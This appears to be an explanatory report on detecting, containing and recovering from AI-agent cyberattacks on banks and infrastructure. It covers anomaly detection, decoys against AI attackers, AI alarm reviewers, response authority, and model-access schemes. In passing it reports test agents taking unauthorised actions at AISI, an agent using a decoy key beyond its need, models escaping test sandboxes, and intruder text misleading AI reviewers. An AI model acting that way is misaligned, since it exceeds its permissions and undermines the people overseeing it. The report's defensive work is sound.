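A signature describes something defenders have already seen in an attack, such as the hash of a malicious file or the address of a server that attackers use. Security software compares files and traffic with a list of signatures. The method is fast, needs little computing power, raises few false alarms, and still catches the many attackers who reuse old tools. But because signatures come from earlier attacks, none exists for a tool that an AI agent has just written to attack one particular bank.

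Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues note in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (2026) that older automated attacks ran the same routine on every infected machine, so one shared signature could stop them all. They expect defenders to lose this advantage against agents that adapt at each step. An early example is LAMEHUG, malware that Russian state-sponsored hackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025. It got its commands from a language model during the attack, which left fewer fixed instructions for a signature to match.

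Behavioural signatures stay useful longer than file signatures, because an attacker with a new tool still has to explore the network and try logins. Balassone and colleagues told their AI attackers to imitate five state-backed groups, but all 20 runs began with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing. Agents may therefore vary less than Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect. But all 20 runs used the same model and agent software, so a wider mix of attackers might vary more.

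### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detection does not require an attack to have been seen before. Software uses weeks of records to build a baseline of normal activity for each account and machine, including its working hours, the systems it contacts and how much data it moves. It then flags departures from that baseline.

In the hypothetical bank intrusion, the shared backup account had full rights on nearly every server, so no permission check would have stopped it from connecting to the payments database. But its job involved only a few servers, and a baseline would have shown that it had never contacted the payments server before.

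*From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes three signs in login records that a machine is at work: no breaks for rest, unusually regular intervals, and actions too fast for a person. The paper tested whether language models could use these signs, but gave the models written descriptions of the activity instead of raw logs, so the test was easier than a bank's real task. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds that an agent directed by a person has a different rhythm, because it waits for that person between instructions.

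A nightly backup program also works without rest, at regular intervals and faster than any person, so these signs are most useful on accounts that belong to people. On a program's account, a new destination or an unusual amount of data is a more useful sign.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a bank's systems record 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

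- Real alarms: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The detector raises about 10,090 alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of them are real. If each takes five minutes to check, the bank needs about 840 hours of work, or 105 people on eight-hour shifts. Most of these people would never see a real attack, and they would probably start closing alarms without looking closely.

This is the base-rate problem. Harmless events outnumber malicious ones by so much that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Catching every malicious event would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 100, to about 0.0009%.

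#### Linking alarms along an attack path

An intruder's actions are connected, while most false alarms are unrelated. Suppose the bank's events are spread evenly across 50,000 accounts and the intruder is using five of them. The detector labels each alarm as an entry, a lateral movement or an approach to an important system. Staff investigate only when one account produces all three, in that order, within a day.

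An average account has 0.2 false alarms a day. If these occur at random and each label is equally likely, about 1 account in 21,000 completes the sequence by chance each day, or about two false cases across the bank. If the intruder's five accounts all complete it, staff have about seven cases to investigate, five of which are real.

Darktrace, a company that sells anomaly detection, describes a real case of this kind. An intruder used a stolen account to change email rules and send phishing messages, which led to connections with suspicious servers. Together these events revealed the intrusion, though no single one was decisive.

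The calculation is too optimistic because false alarms often come in groups. An administrator who moves a database to a new server may log in from an unfamiliar machine, contact several systems and copy a lot of data in one afternoon. Staff can check such a case against the list of approved changes. An intruder may also use a different account at each stage, so the software should follow connections on the attack graph as well as individual accounts.

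#### Slow intrusions

An intruder who takes a month to move through the network would not trigger a rule that covers one day. The bank could extend the rule to 30 days, but each account would then average six false alarms. About 32% of accounts would complete the sequence by chance, producing around 16,000 false cases.

The bank can still use the longer period for a small part of its network. If only 200 accounts can reach the payments database, the same rule produces about 65 false cases a month among them, or two a day. Removing unnecessary access therefore makes a slow intruder easier to find, as well as closing attack paths.

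#### Poisoned baselines

A baseline can also include an intruder's behaviour as normal if the intruder was already in the network when the software started learning, or if the activity grows slowly while the baseline keeps updating. Data transfers that grow by 2% a day double in five weeks, although no day looks very different from the one before.

Staff can compare current activity with an older baseline from a period they have since investigated, and with other accounts that do the same job. They should also set some fixed limits. If a clerk normally opens 60 customer records a day, the system can block the account at 500, regardless of the baseline.

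### Decoys

A decoy is an account, file or system that no honest user has a reason to touch. An entire decoy system is called a honeypot. *PHANTOM* (2026) also lists fake user accounts, files, database records, credentials and password hashes. A fake password hash raises an alarm if someone steals the password database, cracks the hash and tries to log in with the resulting password.

Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because they generate few events. If a legitimate user or program touches a decoy by mistake once a day, and an intruder also touches one that day, half of the day's decoy alarms are real. An intruder gains little by moving slowly, because a single touch raises an alarm.

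Ghifiardi's experiments show why the placement of decoys matters. In the first, a small AI model found a real access key that a test system was leaking, used it to steal records, and never touched the decoys nearby. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model. The system leaked a real key in 20 sessions, had no leak in 20, and leaked a decoy key in the other 20.

| State of the leak | Sessions in which the agent stole records | Sessions in which a decoy exposed the agent |
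|---|---|---|
| Open | 20 of 20 | None |
| Closed | 0 of 20 | None |
| Replaced by a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented the thefts, while the decoy only revealed that someone had tried. A bank should therefore close a real weakness even if there is a decoy beside it. Ghifiardi also told the agent where to look, so a decoy in a large network would probably do worse than 19 in 20.

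### Whether AI agents are easier to catch than people

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai on research by Prinos, Brush and Denton, provides the most direct comparison, between 21 AI models and 47 human security testers. The models examined 174 samples of material that an attacker might see, such as file lists and web traffic, and marked what they would attack. The models chose the bait 78.5% of the time and the human testers 37%. When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked about 73% of the time.

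The models also identified 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the people. The models may have marked more of everything, which this test did not penalize. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered a single prompt without tools or memory. An agent in a real network may behave differently when it can check its guesses and has to avoid setting off an alarm.

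Live tests also suggest that decoys work against AI. Tracebit, which sells decoys, ran 951 attacks by ten models in a cloud environment and scored 599 of them. Of the agents that gained administrator rights, 95.9% had touched a decoy before their first critical action. The median time to the first touch was under two minutes.

Telling attacking agents about decoys hindered them in one study but helped them spot the decoys in another. When Tracebit's agents were told that there might be decoys, the share of full compromises fell from 20% to 3%. *Rouxii* (2026) found that agents recognised honeypots 97% of the time when their instructions covered deception, compared with 19% otherwise. The results are compatible, because a vague warning may make an agent hesitate, while specific advice helps it tell real systems from fake ones. A bank can disclose that it uses decoys, but it should keep their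 locations and designs secret and avoid standard honeypots that look the same everywhere.

Decoys can also slow an agent down. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested traps such as misleading reports and slow services in an environment that already had ordinary decoys. Adding the traps cut the number of runs that reached at least one goal from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, but took an average of 81 minutes instead of 9. Tracebit says more capable models are harder to deceive, so a bank should rely on these traps to delay an agent, not to stop it.

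#### Noisy at first, quieter later

Balassone and colleagues recorded how long an AI defender took to notice an AI attacker. In the 13 runs with a recorded time, detection took between 8 minutes and about 2 hours, with a median of about 30 minutes. The defender never noticed the attacker in four more runs according to the paper's detailed results, or three according to its text. Scanning and password guessing revealed most of the attackers, some of which tried tens of thousands of passwords.

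The attackers became harder to detect once they had taken over the defender's management tool, because their commands then looked like routine administration. In one run, an attacker took control of the whole company network within 84 minutes without the defender noticing. Changing the default passwords on security tools before the attack was the most effective measure in the study.

No run used traditional ways of hiding, such as disguising network traffic. But the researchers left testing instructions that emphasise stealth to later work, and an operator who gave such instructions might get quieter behaviour from the same model. The flat evasion scores in Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra are somewhat reassuring.

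The evidence suggests that today's AI agents are often easy to notice while they explore a network and readily fall for decoys, but can be as hard to detect as a human intruder once they have a valid login or a trusted tool. None of these studies, however, compared the alarms that people and agents caused on the same monitored network.

#### Identifying the AI

Defenders often identify a hacking group by its habits, but Balassone and colleagues argue that this will become unreliable if different groups use the same AI agents. A decoy can help identify the AI model instead. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that require the visitor to write something, such as a reason for a change, before giving out fake credentials. They used the visitor's declared name and writing style to identify which of 15 models was attacking, and were right about 90% of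 the time. The writing remained useful when agents were told to give a false name. A match could help a bank link two intrusions, but it would not show who was running the model.

### Using AI to review alarms

AI can do some of the checking that would otherwise need 105 people. Suppose a second system reviews the detector's 10,090 alarms, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so nearly half are real. However, the second system also misses nine real events that the detector had caught.

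*ADR* (2026) proposes a similar two-stage design for monitoring companies' AI agents. A fast, cheap model screens every event and passes anything doubtful to a slower model, which investigates it using information about the company.

The best figures from real use come from Microsoft. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that searches security incidents for activity that other tools missed. It puts alerts and other events on one timeline, forms hypotheses about the attack, and looks for evidence for and against each. In a 120-day trial with customers, it raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and customer feedback indicated that 80.1% of its alerts were correct.

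That 80.1% can't be compared with the hypothetical detector's 0.9%, because Microsoft's agent starts from incidents that other tools have already flagged, where malicious activity is far more common than in 10 million ordinary events. Customers also can't report an attack that neither they nor the agent noticed.

A second AI helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first detector. In an example from *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), a model reconstructed most of an attack correctly but also labeled a harmless program malicious, because someone had downloaded it in a way that attackers often use. An ordinary detector might flag the program for the same reason. The second AI needs other information, such as whether the IT department had approved the download.

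Text written by an intruder can mislead an AI reviewer, just as it can mislead a mapping agent. The reviewer should not be able to switch off a detector or delete an alarm, and staff should regularly check a random sample of the alarms it dismissed.

### When the bank's own agents look suspicious

Legitimate AI agents work at night, move quickly and contact systems in an order no employee would choose. Suppose the invented bank introduces agents that add 2 million events a day, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of those events. That adds 20,000 false alarms a day, so only about 0.3% of all alarms are now real. If the bank stops the false alarms by ignoring anything that looks like an AI agent, it gives intruders an obvious way to avoid detection.

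Legitimate agents may touch decoys too. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but used the decoy key instead, and the system cut off its access. Tracebit says its customers' approved programming agents also set off decoys by accident. It now labels alarms to show whether an approved agent set them off, and tells approved agents to stay away from decoys.

The NCSC advises giving agents their own identities. Each agent can then also have its own baseline, so that monitoring staff can compare a customer-service agent with its own past behaviour rather than an employee's. Mittelsteadt and colleagues go further and recommend digital credentials that let infrastructure operators verify which agent is contacting them, so that an unidentified agent would stand out. Credentials do not show whether an intruder has taken over an approved agent, so an approved agent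 that touches a decoy still needs investigating.

### Whether anomaly detection can keep up

Even successful detection can be too slow. Crisanto and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's estimate that criminals' average breakout time, from first access to first lateral movement, fell to 29 minutes in 2025. The median detection time in Balassone and colleagues' recorded runs was about the same, and their fastest detection, after 8 minutes, came in a run where the attacker went on to take over every machine. If nobody reads an alarm for half an hour, it is often too late to stop the first lateral movement, so the most reliable alarms need to trigger automatic isolation.

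In a real case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team caught its misbehaving test agents after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026, three days after the tests began. Anomaly detection worked, but perhaps not until days after the agents' first unauthorised action.

Long attacks give the defender more than one chance to detect the intruder. If an attack has 20 steps and the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each in time to act, the intruder gets through about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Raising the chance to 15% per step cuts this to about 4%. These figures assume the steps are independent, which is not quite true because an intruder who blends in at one step will probably blend in at the next. Still, Mittelsteadt and colleagues also conclude that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success.

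Anomaly detection can probably still catch an AI intruder where normal behaviour is simple. A turbine controller may communicate with the same three machines every day for years, and a payments server with a few dozen, so a new connection to either is worth investigating immediately. Detection is much less likely to work on employees' laptops or in a software development team, where people and their AI agents do something new every day. A bank with a limited budget should start with protected logs, decoys on the attack paths to its most important systems, and baselines of those systems' normal behaviour, before it tries to monitor everything.

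## Containing an attack and restoring service

An alarm helps only if the bank can act on it before the intruder gets much further. The cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) tell organisations to assume that breaches will happen and to focus on fast containment and recovery, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. The response has seven steps:

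1. Isolate the affected machines from the rest of the network.
2. Revoke every login the intruder has used or could have stolen.
3. Preserve the evidence.
4. Keep the essential service running by other means.
5. Rebuild the affected systems from clean copies.
6. Check the data.
7. Reconnect to other systems and organisations.

Different teams can work on several steps at once. But rebuilding a machine erases the evidence on it, so staff must copy that first. They must also close the attack path before reconnecting the machine, or the intruder can come back the same way.

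### Why 45 minutes is too slow

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' average breakout time was 29 minutes in 2025, which implies about 48 minutes the year before. CrowdStrike sells fast detection and response, and it can count only the intrusions it sees.

Suppose a bank takes 10 minutes to detect an intruder, 20 to work out whether the alarm is real and 15 to decide what to do. It responds after 45 minutes, but an average intruder first moves laterally after 29, so the response is 16 minutes too late. If software isolates the machine two minutes after detection, the response comes at 12 minutes, 17 minutes before the average intruder would move.

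Many intruders break out faster than the average of 29 minutes. If an intruder is equally likely to break out in any given minute, isolation after 12 minutes comes in time in about 66% of intrusions, and a response after 45 minutes does in about 21%. Only barriers already in place can stop very fast attacks. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike saw took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion data theft began within four minutes.

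The bank has to shorten both the decision and the checking. If the person on duty decides in two minutes instead of 15, the response still comes at 32 minutes. Having an AI reviewer do the checking in three minutes, for example, would bring the total down to 15. In a joint statement, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury say that firms should consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks.

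Ten minutes is also an optimistic detection time, since the AI defender in Balassone and colleagues' tests typically needed about 30 minutes. A late response is still worthwhile, because an intruder who has reached a second machine may be several steps from the payments database.

### When automatic isolation does the damage

According to the European Systemic Risk Board, an immediate automated response to an incident may interrupt a working service, while a slower one gives attackers more time inside the systems. For example, a bank that automatically takes its payment system offline after a false alarm causes an outage without stopping an attack.

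Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, L the damage that immediate action prevents if the alarm is real, and H the cost of that action if the alarm is false. Acting at once is worthwhile if q × L is greater than (1 − q) × H, so q has to be above H ÷ (H + L). The table uses invented costs.

| Automatic action | Cost if the alarm is false (H) | Damage prevented if it is real (L) | Minimum chance that the alarm is real |
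|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one employee's laptop | €500 | €50,000 | 1% |
| Take the payments server offline | €3 million | €2 million | 60% |
| Let the payments server accept connections only from the payments application | €50,000 | €2 million | 2.4% |

If half of the alarms from a bank's decoys indicate real intrusions, one alarm justifies isolating the laptop or restricting the server's connections, but not stopping payments. Restricting connections causes little disruption because customers can still pay, though it would prevent less damage if the intruder already controlled the server or the payments application. A bank that prepares narrow actions like this can act on much weaker evidence than it would need to stop payments.

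An intruder who learns the rules for automatic isolation can trigger it deliberately, and a faulty detection rule could isolate thousands of healthy machines at once. The software therefore needs a limit on how many machines it can isolate, such as 20 an hour, and should never isolate a main server and its backup together without a person's approval.

#### Who may decide what

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, says automated responses should be approved in advance, narrow in scope and reversible. One way to divide the decisions is as follows.

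| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop or end one employee's sessions | Software |
| Restrict connections to an important server | Software, which alerts the duty officer at once |
| Disable a shared administrator account or one that a program uses | Security officer on duty |
| Stop a customer service, such as payments | A named executive or deputy |
| Disconnect from a clearing or settlement system | A named executive, in contact with that system's operator |
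| Shut down a turbine or switch off a power line | Control-room staff, who can judge the physical danger |
| Erase a machine | The head of the investigation, once the evidence is safe |

The bank has to authorise these people in writing before an attack. *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), by Australia's two main financial regulators, APRA and ASIC, reports on nine meetings they held with more than 380 organisations. It advises firms to treat it as a priority gap if they would first debate key shutdown or recovery decisions during an incident.

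Someone with the authority to stop a service must be reachable at any hour, by a phone that does not depend on the bank's network. They also need to know that the board will support them if the alarm turns out to be false. Otherwise they will probably wait for more evidence, which gives the intruder more time.

### Removing the intruder without losing the evidence

Staff should normally disconnect an affected machine but leave it switched on, to preserve the evidence in its memory. Telecommunications engineers who isolate a router remotely may lock themselves out too, so they need a separate management connection or someone who can go to the site, as T-Mobile's staff did when they cut a compromised system's cable.

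Changing a stolen password may not remove the intruder, because open sessions can stay open and the tokens and keys that programs use may keep working. Staff have to cancel these too, including any stored on the affected machines. At the invented bank, this would mean disabling the shared backup account, so staff would have to arrange another way to run that night's backups.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing whether an organisation can quickly block network traffic and reset every user's password. A test might show that the reset locks out the response team, or that the help desk needs three days to let 10,000 employees back in. If an intruder controls the directory that manages accounts, staff have to regain control of it before resetting passwords. Otherwise, the intruder could create a new account as soon as the reset finished.

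Investigators need the evidence for recovery as well as for any prosecution. They use it to work out when the intruder arrived, and that date determines which backups are safe. AI can speed this up. Crisanto and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke in, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

### How long a service may be down

An impact tolerance is the longest service disruption that an operator may accept. British regulators expect financial firms to set one for each important service and show they can stay within it in "severe but plausible" scenarios, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*.

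*Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) explains the tolerance that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has set for payments. Firms should be able to complete each payment by the end of the day it is due. If payments have to finish by 18:00, an attack at 09:00 leaves nine hours to recover and one at 16:30 leaves 90 minutes. The committee accepts that meeting the deadline may be impossible or undesirable, for instance if a firm cannot trust its records. Firms must have a plan for such cases to limit the harm to the financial system.

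Time alone is a crude measure of an outage's harm. A two-hour outage could delay 50,000 small card purchases or one €2 billion transfer that another bank needs before it can make its own payments. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the most mature British firms also set tolerances for the value and number of transactions affected.

An operator can compare its tolerance with a realistic estimate of recovery time. Suppose a bank needs one hour to isolate its payment system, three to copy evidence, eight to rebuild, six to check the data and 24 to convince its partners that reconnecting is safe. That comes to 42 hours if the steps run one after another. Halving the rebuilding time saves only four hours, so the bank cannot meet a same-day tolerance by rebuilding faster. It needs another way to make payments for nearly two days.

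#### Manual fallbacks

A manual fallback can work if staff know which transactions matter most. Suppose a bank makes 200,000 payments a day, and 300 of them are so large or urgent that a delay would harm other institutions. If staff can process 40 an hour by hand, the 300 would take seven and a half hours, while all 200,000 would take 5,000 hours. The list of the 300 must be available without the payment system, and staff must already have practised the manual process.

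In the Bank of England's 2024 test, which simulated an attack on the data used to settle transactions, some firms decided not to process anything during the disruption. They feared that manual payments would make their records harder to reconcile later. Some also believed that rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritising particular customers.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces those rules, disagrees. It said that prioritising payments to protect the financial system is unlikely to break the rules, and that rigidly processing payments in the order they arrived is more likely to break them. Reconciliation is a stronger concern, but a bank can reduce the problem by giving every manual payment a unique number and recording it in a separate ledger.

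A power company's fallback may be to run the plant disconnected from the office network. Australian guidance from October 2025 urges operators of essential services to identify vital operational technology, be able to isolate it and keep trusted offline backups, according to CADE's *Australia issues new CI Fortify guidance to protect critical infrastructure*. Staff need to find out beforehand what the plant receives from the office network, such as production schedules or fuel orders, and work out how to get that information by phone.

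### Rebuilding from clean copies

An intruder with administrator rights can often delete or encrypt any backup that is reachable from the network, so at least one copy should be offline or on storage where nobody can change it before a set date. The Australian Signals Directorate says backups should be recent, tested, and protected from unauthorised access, modification and deletion.

An intact backup can still contain an intruder's hidden program. If the intruder has been in the network for 60 days and the bank keeps backups for 30, every backup may contain it. Staff should reinstall the operating system and applications from the makers' originals and restore only the data from the backup. They also need offline copies of the settings so that they can configure reinstalled systems, such as payments servers, as they were before.

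Staff usually have to restore the account directory before the systems that depend on it for logins. They should work from machines that have never been connected to the affected network.

Only a full test shows how long restoration takes. Copying back 40 terabytes at 500 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours, not counting the time needed to check the records. A bank that tests its backups by restoring a few files would not discover this until it had to restore everything after an attack.

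### Why corrupted records are harder to recover than lost ones

If a disk fails at noon, the bank knows what it has lost and can restore the last good copy, then replay the transactions made since. But if an intruder has been quietly changing records, the bank may not know which ones are false or when the changes began, and its recent backups will contain the same errors.

Suppose an intruder altered 500 of a bank's 10 million account records nine days ago. The bank can restore the copy from ten days ago, but at 2 million transactions a day, it then has to replay about 20 million. Some of those transactions, such as withdrawals the bank should have refused, will have depended on false balances. If the bank keeps the current records instead, it has to find the 500 altered ones. A random sample of 1,000 records would have about a 5% chance of including any of them.

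Staff have to check each account as well as the bank's total, because an intruder who takes €100 from one account and adds it to another leaves the total unchanged. They have to recalculate each balance from a trusted opening balance and a separate transaction log, then compare the result with the current balance. For payments to other banks, they can also use the settlement system's records. The comparison works only if the intruder could not change both the transaction log and the accounts database, so the two need different administrators.

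Corrupted data usually also causes an outage, because the bank has to stop using records it cannot trust. Mackinnon and Benjamin note that this makes resuming service more complicated. A short pause can limit the damage, since staff will have to correct every new transaction based on a false balance. But a long pause can itself threaten financial stability, and firms may find it hard to tell when a pause has become too long.

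### Disconnecting and reconnecting

A bank under attack may disconnect from a clearing or settlement system to protect the other members, or those members may disconnect from the bank. Full disconnection also rules out any manual fallback that uses the same connection. Mackinnon and Benjamin encourage firms to explore whether they could keep a reduced connection, which might be enough for the most important payments. Technology and business staff need to plan this together, because the people who cut the connection may not know which payments depend on it.

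Reconnecting can take longer than repairing the systems. Firms in the 2024 test acknowledged that waiting for outside assurance could push them past both their own impact tolerances and the Financial Policy Committee's. A bank can save time by agreeing with its partners beforehand what evidence they will accept. That evidence would include how the intruder got in, how the bank closed the path, which machines it rebuilt and how it checked the data. The bank can then start with a few small payments and add more in stages.

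The backlog also takes time to clear. A system that can handle 50,000 payments an hour and normally receives 40,000 can clear only 10,000 delayed payments an hour. After a six-hour outage, it needs 24 hours to catch up if new payments keep arriving at the normal rate. Meanwhile, customers may be short of money they expected to receive. Banks in the test could lend to them, but did not know enough about customers' needs to be sure they could keep lending in a longer incident.

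### What a convincing exercise tests

An organisation can easily pass an exercise in which it is the only victim, its suppliers all answer the phone and the attacker follows a script. A convincing exercise has three harder conditions:

- Several firms are under attack at once, so they compete for the same outside investigators and cannot rely on one another for help.
- A shared supplier is down, and perhaps the fallback that depends on it too.
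- The attacker adapts within minutes. If the team blocks the remote-access page at 10:05, the intruder should be trying a supplier's connection by 10:10.

An AI agent can play the attacker in a copy of the network, as in Balassone and colleagues' experiments. In a discussion exercise, an experienced tester can play the attacker, choosing each move in response to the team's decisions.

Mackinnon and Benjamin list ways to make a scenario more severe, such as starting it near the close of the market or adding unrelated bad news. They also say a scenario may need to assume that some protections fail, including the first backup. If every exercise assumes the backup works, nobody finds out what the bank would do without it.

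#### Banks

Quantum Dawn VIII, the largest recent American exercise, met two of the three conditions. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, ran it in November 2025 with about 1,000 people from more than 100 financial institutions, public bodies and other organisations. In the scenario, a hurricane flooded data centres in New Jersey, somebody cut a transatlantic cable, and ransomware that used a zero-day hit a fictional clearing house (SIFMA, 2026). The clearing house disconnected itself, and the main American settlement organisation cut it off too. The published scenario does not mention an attacker who adapted to the participants' actions.

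Nearly two-thirds of participants were highly confident that their organisation could respond. The event consisted of discussions, polls and expert panels, so it did not test whether they could. Participants were comfortable with the storm scenario but found the cable cut hardest, partly because firms had not fully mapped what depended on their telecommunications links.

Only 35% of respondents reported having emergency credentials that let essential staff reach their workplaces when the authorities have closed an area. This access matters in a cyberattack because some machines need hands-on repair. SIFMA also asks what a firm would do if its plan relied on remote work and the incident stopped people working from home.

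British exercises have found that firms disagree about when to stop a service. In an earlier Bank of England exercise, banks differed widely in their willingness to suspend services when they could not trust their data, according to Data Protection Report (2019). They also had limited ability to take over a paralysed bank's work, because each stored its data differently. The 2024 test again found firms divided over whether to keep processing payments.

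British firms reported that exercises improve decision-making and communication in real incidents when senior managers stay actively involved, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes good practice examples from Cyber Coordination Group*.

#### Power and telecommunications

The North American power industry holds an exercise called GridEx. The eighth, in November 2025, combined cyber and physical threats and attracted nearly 50% more participants than the one before. Telecommunications, gas and water organisations also took part, SecurityWeek reports. Including them makes the exercise more realistic, because these sectors and the power companies depend on one another.

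One recommendation afterwards, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, was to improve communication between the organisations that oversee the grid in each region and the council that represents the industry's leaders. The previous GridEx had raised a similar problem. Daily Energy Insider reported that leaders from 75 organisations had to respond to attacks on substations while cyberattacks made their established channels harder to use.

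Better communication would help, but operators should also run timed tests, because talking through an attack does not show how long a utility needs to restore a control system. In each test, staff isolate real or copied equipment, switch to the fallback, restore from the offline backup and check the result. The operator can then compare the measured time with its impact tolerance.

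## Sharing models, warnings and rules between institutions

A bank can practise on its own for an attack, but AI companies, software maintainers and governments decide who gets the strongest AI models, when the public learns of flaws in shared software, and what security the bank's suppliers must provide by law. The right choices depend partly on whether the new models help attackers or defenders more, and experts disagree about that.

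### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The argument that attackers gain more rests on the unequal burden that Aldasoro and colleagues describe, because a defender has to protect every system while an attacker needs only one way in. A tool that makes flaws easier to find can therefore favour attackers, even if both sides adopt it at the same pace.

Suppose a bank has 5,000 systems, and one in ten has a flaw that an attacker could use. Checking a system costs $1,000 without AI and $10 with it. Repairing a flaw costs $2,000 in staff time with or without AI. An attacker checks systems at random across this bank and similar banks until they find a vulnerable one.

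| | Bank's cost to check every system and repair the flaws | Attacker's average cost to find one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $6 million | $10,000 |
| With AI, at first | $1.05 million | $100 |
| With AI, once nine in ten flaws are gone | $150,000 | $1,000 |

AI cuts the attacker's cost by 99% but the bank's by only about 83%, because repairs cost as much as before. The attacker has to search longer as the bank fixes its flaws, but the attacker's cost returns to $10,000 only when the bank has fixed 99% of them.

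The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) expects a similar sequence, with a "decisive short to medium-term advantage for attackers" before defenders probably benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier technologies. Most of its reasons for the delay concern repairs. Banks have to keep services running and test each change, and they depend on slow suppliers, old systems and open-source projects that cannot produce patches fast enough. The ESRB does not say how long the attackers' advantage will last, which makes its forecast hard to test.

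The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar view on 16 November. In *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, Wendelborn and three colleagues (2026) argue that cheap agents make attacks easier to launch, while defenders pay for the most advanced models and regulation slows their decisions. They expect this to put defenders at a disadvantage at least in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

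Their attack data cannot settle the question, because the database covers only publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure, and leaves out many ransomware cases. Its compilers also broadened their inclusion rules in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise. Spain's central bank, Banco de España (2026), calls the balance between attack and defence uncertain.

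#### Organisations with less money

The ESRB expects poorly resourced institutions to fall behind because some security costs do not shrink with the size of the firm. A team that monitors a network around the clock might cost €3 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a bank that takes in €3 billion, and 10% for one that takes in €30 million.

Small firms can buy some of this protection. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand says they may rely particularly heavily on outside experts and suppliers, according to News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026). That makes them vulnerable if a supplier fails, but a small bank whose cloud provider patches within hours may be safer than a large one with 20-year-old servers. The ESRB suggests that firms add AI tools to their existing joint security projects, which would spread the fixed costs.

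#### Doing familiar things faster

Crisanto and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that supports financial supervisors, conclude that AI leaves the foundations of cyber defence unchanged. Firms still need to patch, limit access, monitor and recover, but they need to do so much faster.

This view is about what defenders should do, so it could be right whether attackers or defenders gain more. It would look wrong if organisations that did all of this quickly still suffered more breaches, and more serious ones. The Zero Energy results give some reason to doubt it, though nobody was defending that network.

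#### Evidence that would help settle it

Repeated scans of the same software would show whether its flaws are running out. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and say it is unclear whether the number will fall again. The ESRB's long-term optimism will look justified if each stronger model finds fewer flaws in Firefox than the last, but attackers will keep finding new ways in if each model finds as many as before.

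Researchers could use breach reports to test the other two claims. For the Financial Stability Institute's view, they could compare breach rates at firms that patch exposed systems within days and at firms that take weeks. To see whether poorer organisations are falling behind, they could compare small and large firms with similar security practices. Supervisors are well placed to collect this information because they can ask every firm the same questions.

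Share prices are less useful because a fall can have more than one explanation. Shares in several cyber security companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos. Many people thought investors expected existing security products to become obsolete, but Aldasoro and colleagues note that investors may instead have expected firms to defend themselves better with AI and buy fewer security products.

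### Who gets the strongest models first

If attackers will have an advantage for a while, AI companies can shorten that period by giving defenders their strongest models first. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. The company judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. The first partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. More than 50 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

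On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking. Glasswing members could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February, relies more on verifying users. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone in April, and verified security workers face fewer restrictions when using it for authorised defence. In May OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It said this version was meant to refuse fewer legitimate security requests, but not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

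At first, Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public, while OpenAI mainly limited what the public could do with its own. The two approaches have since become more alike. OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and told the US government who they were. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another of its access schemes to create three tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). It released Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic says this version finds vulnerabilities better and escapes from test environments less often (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

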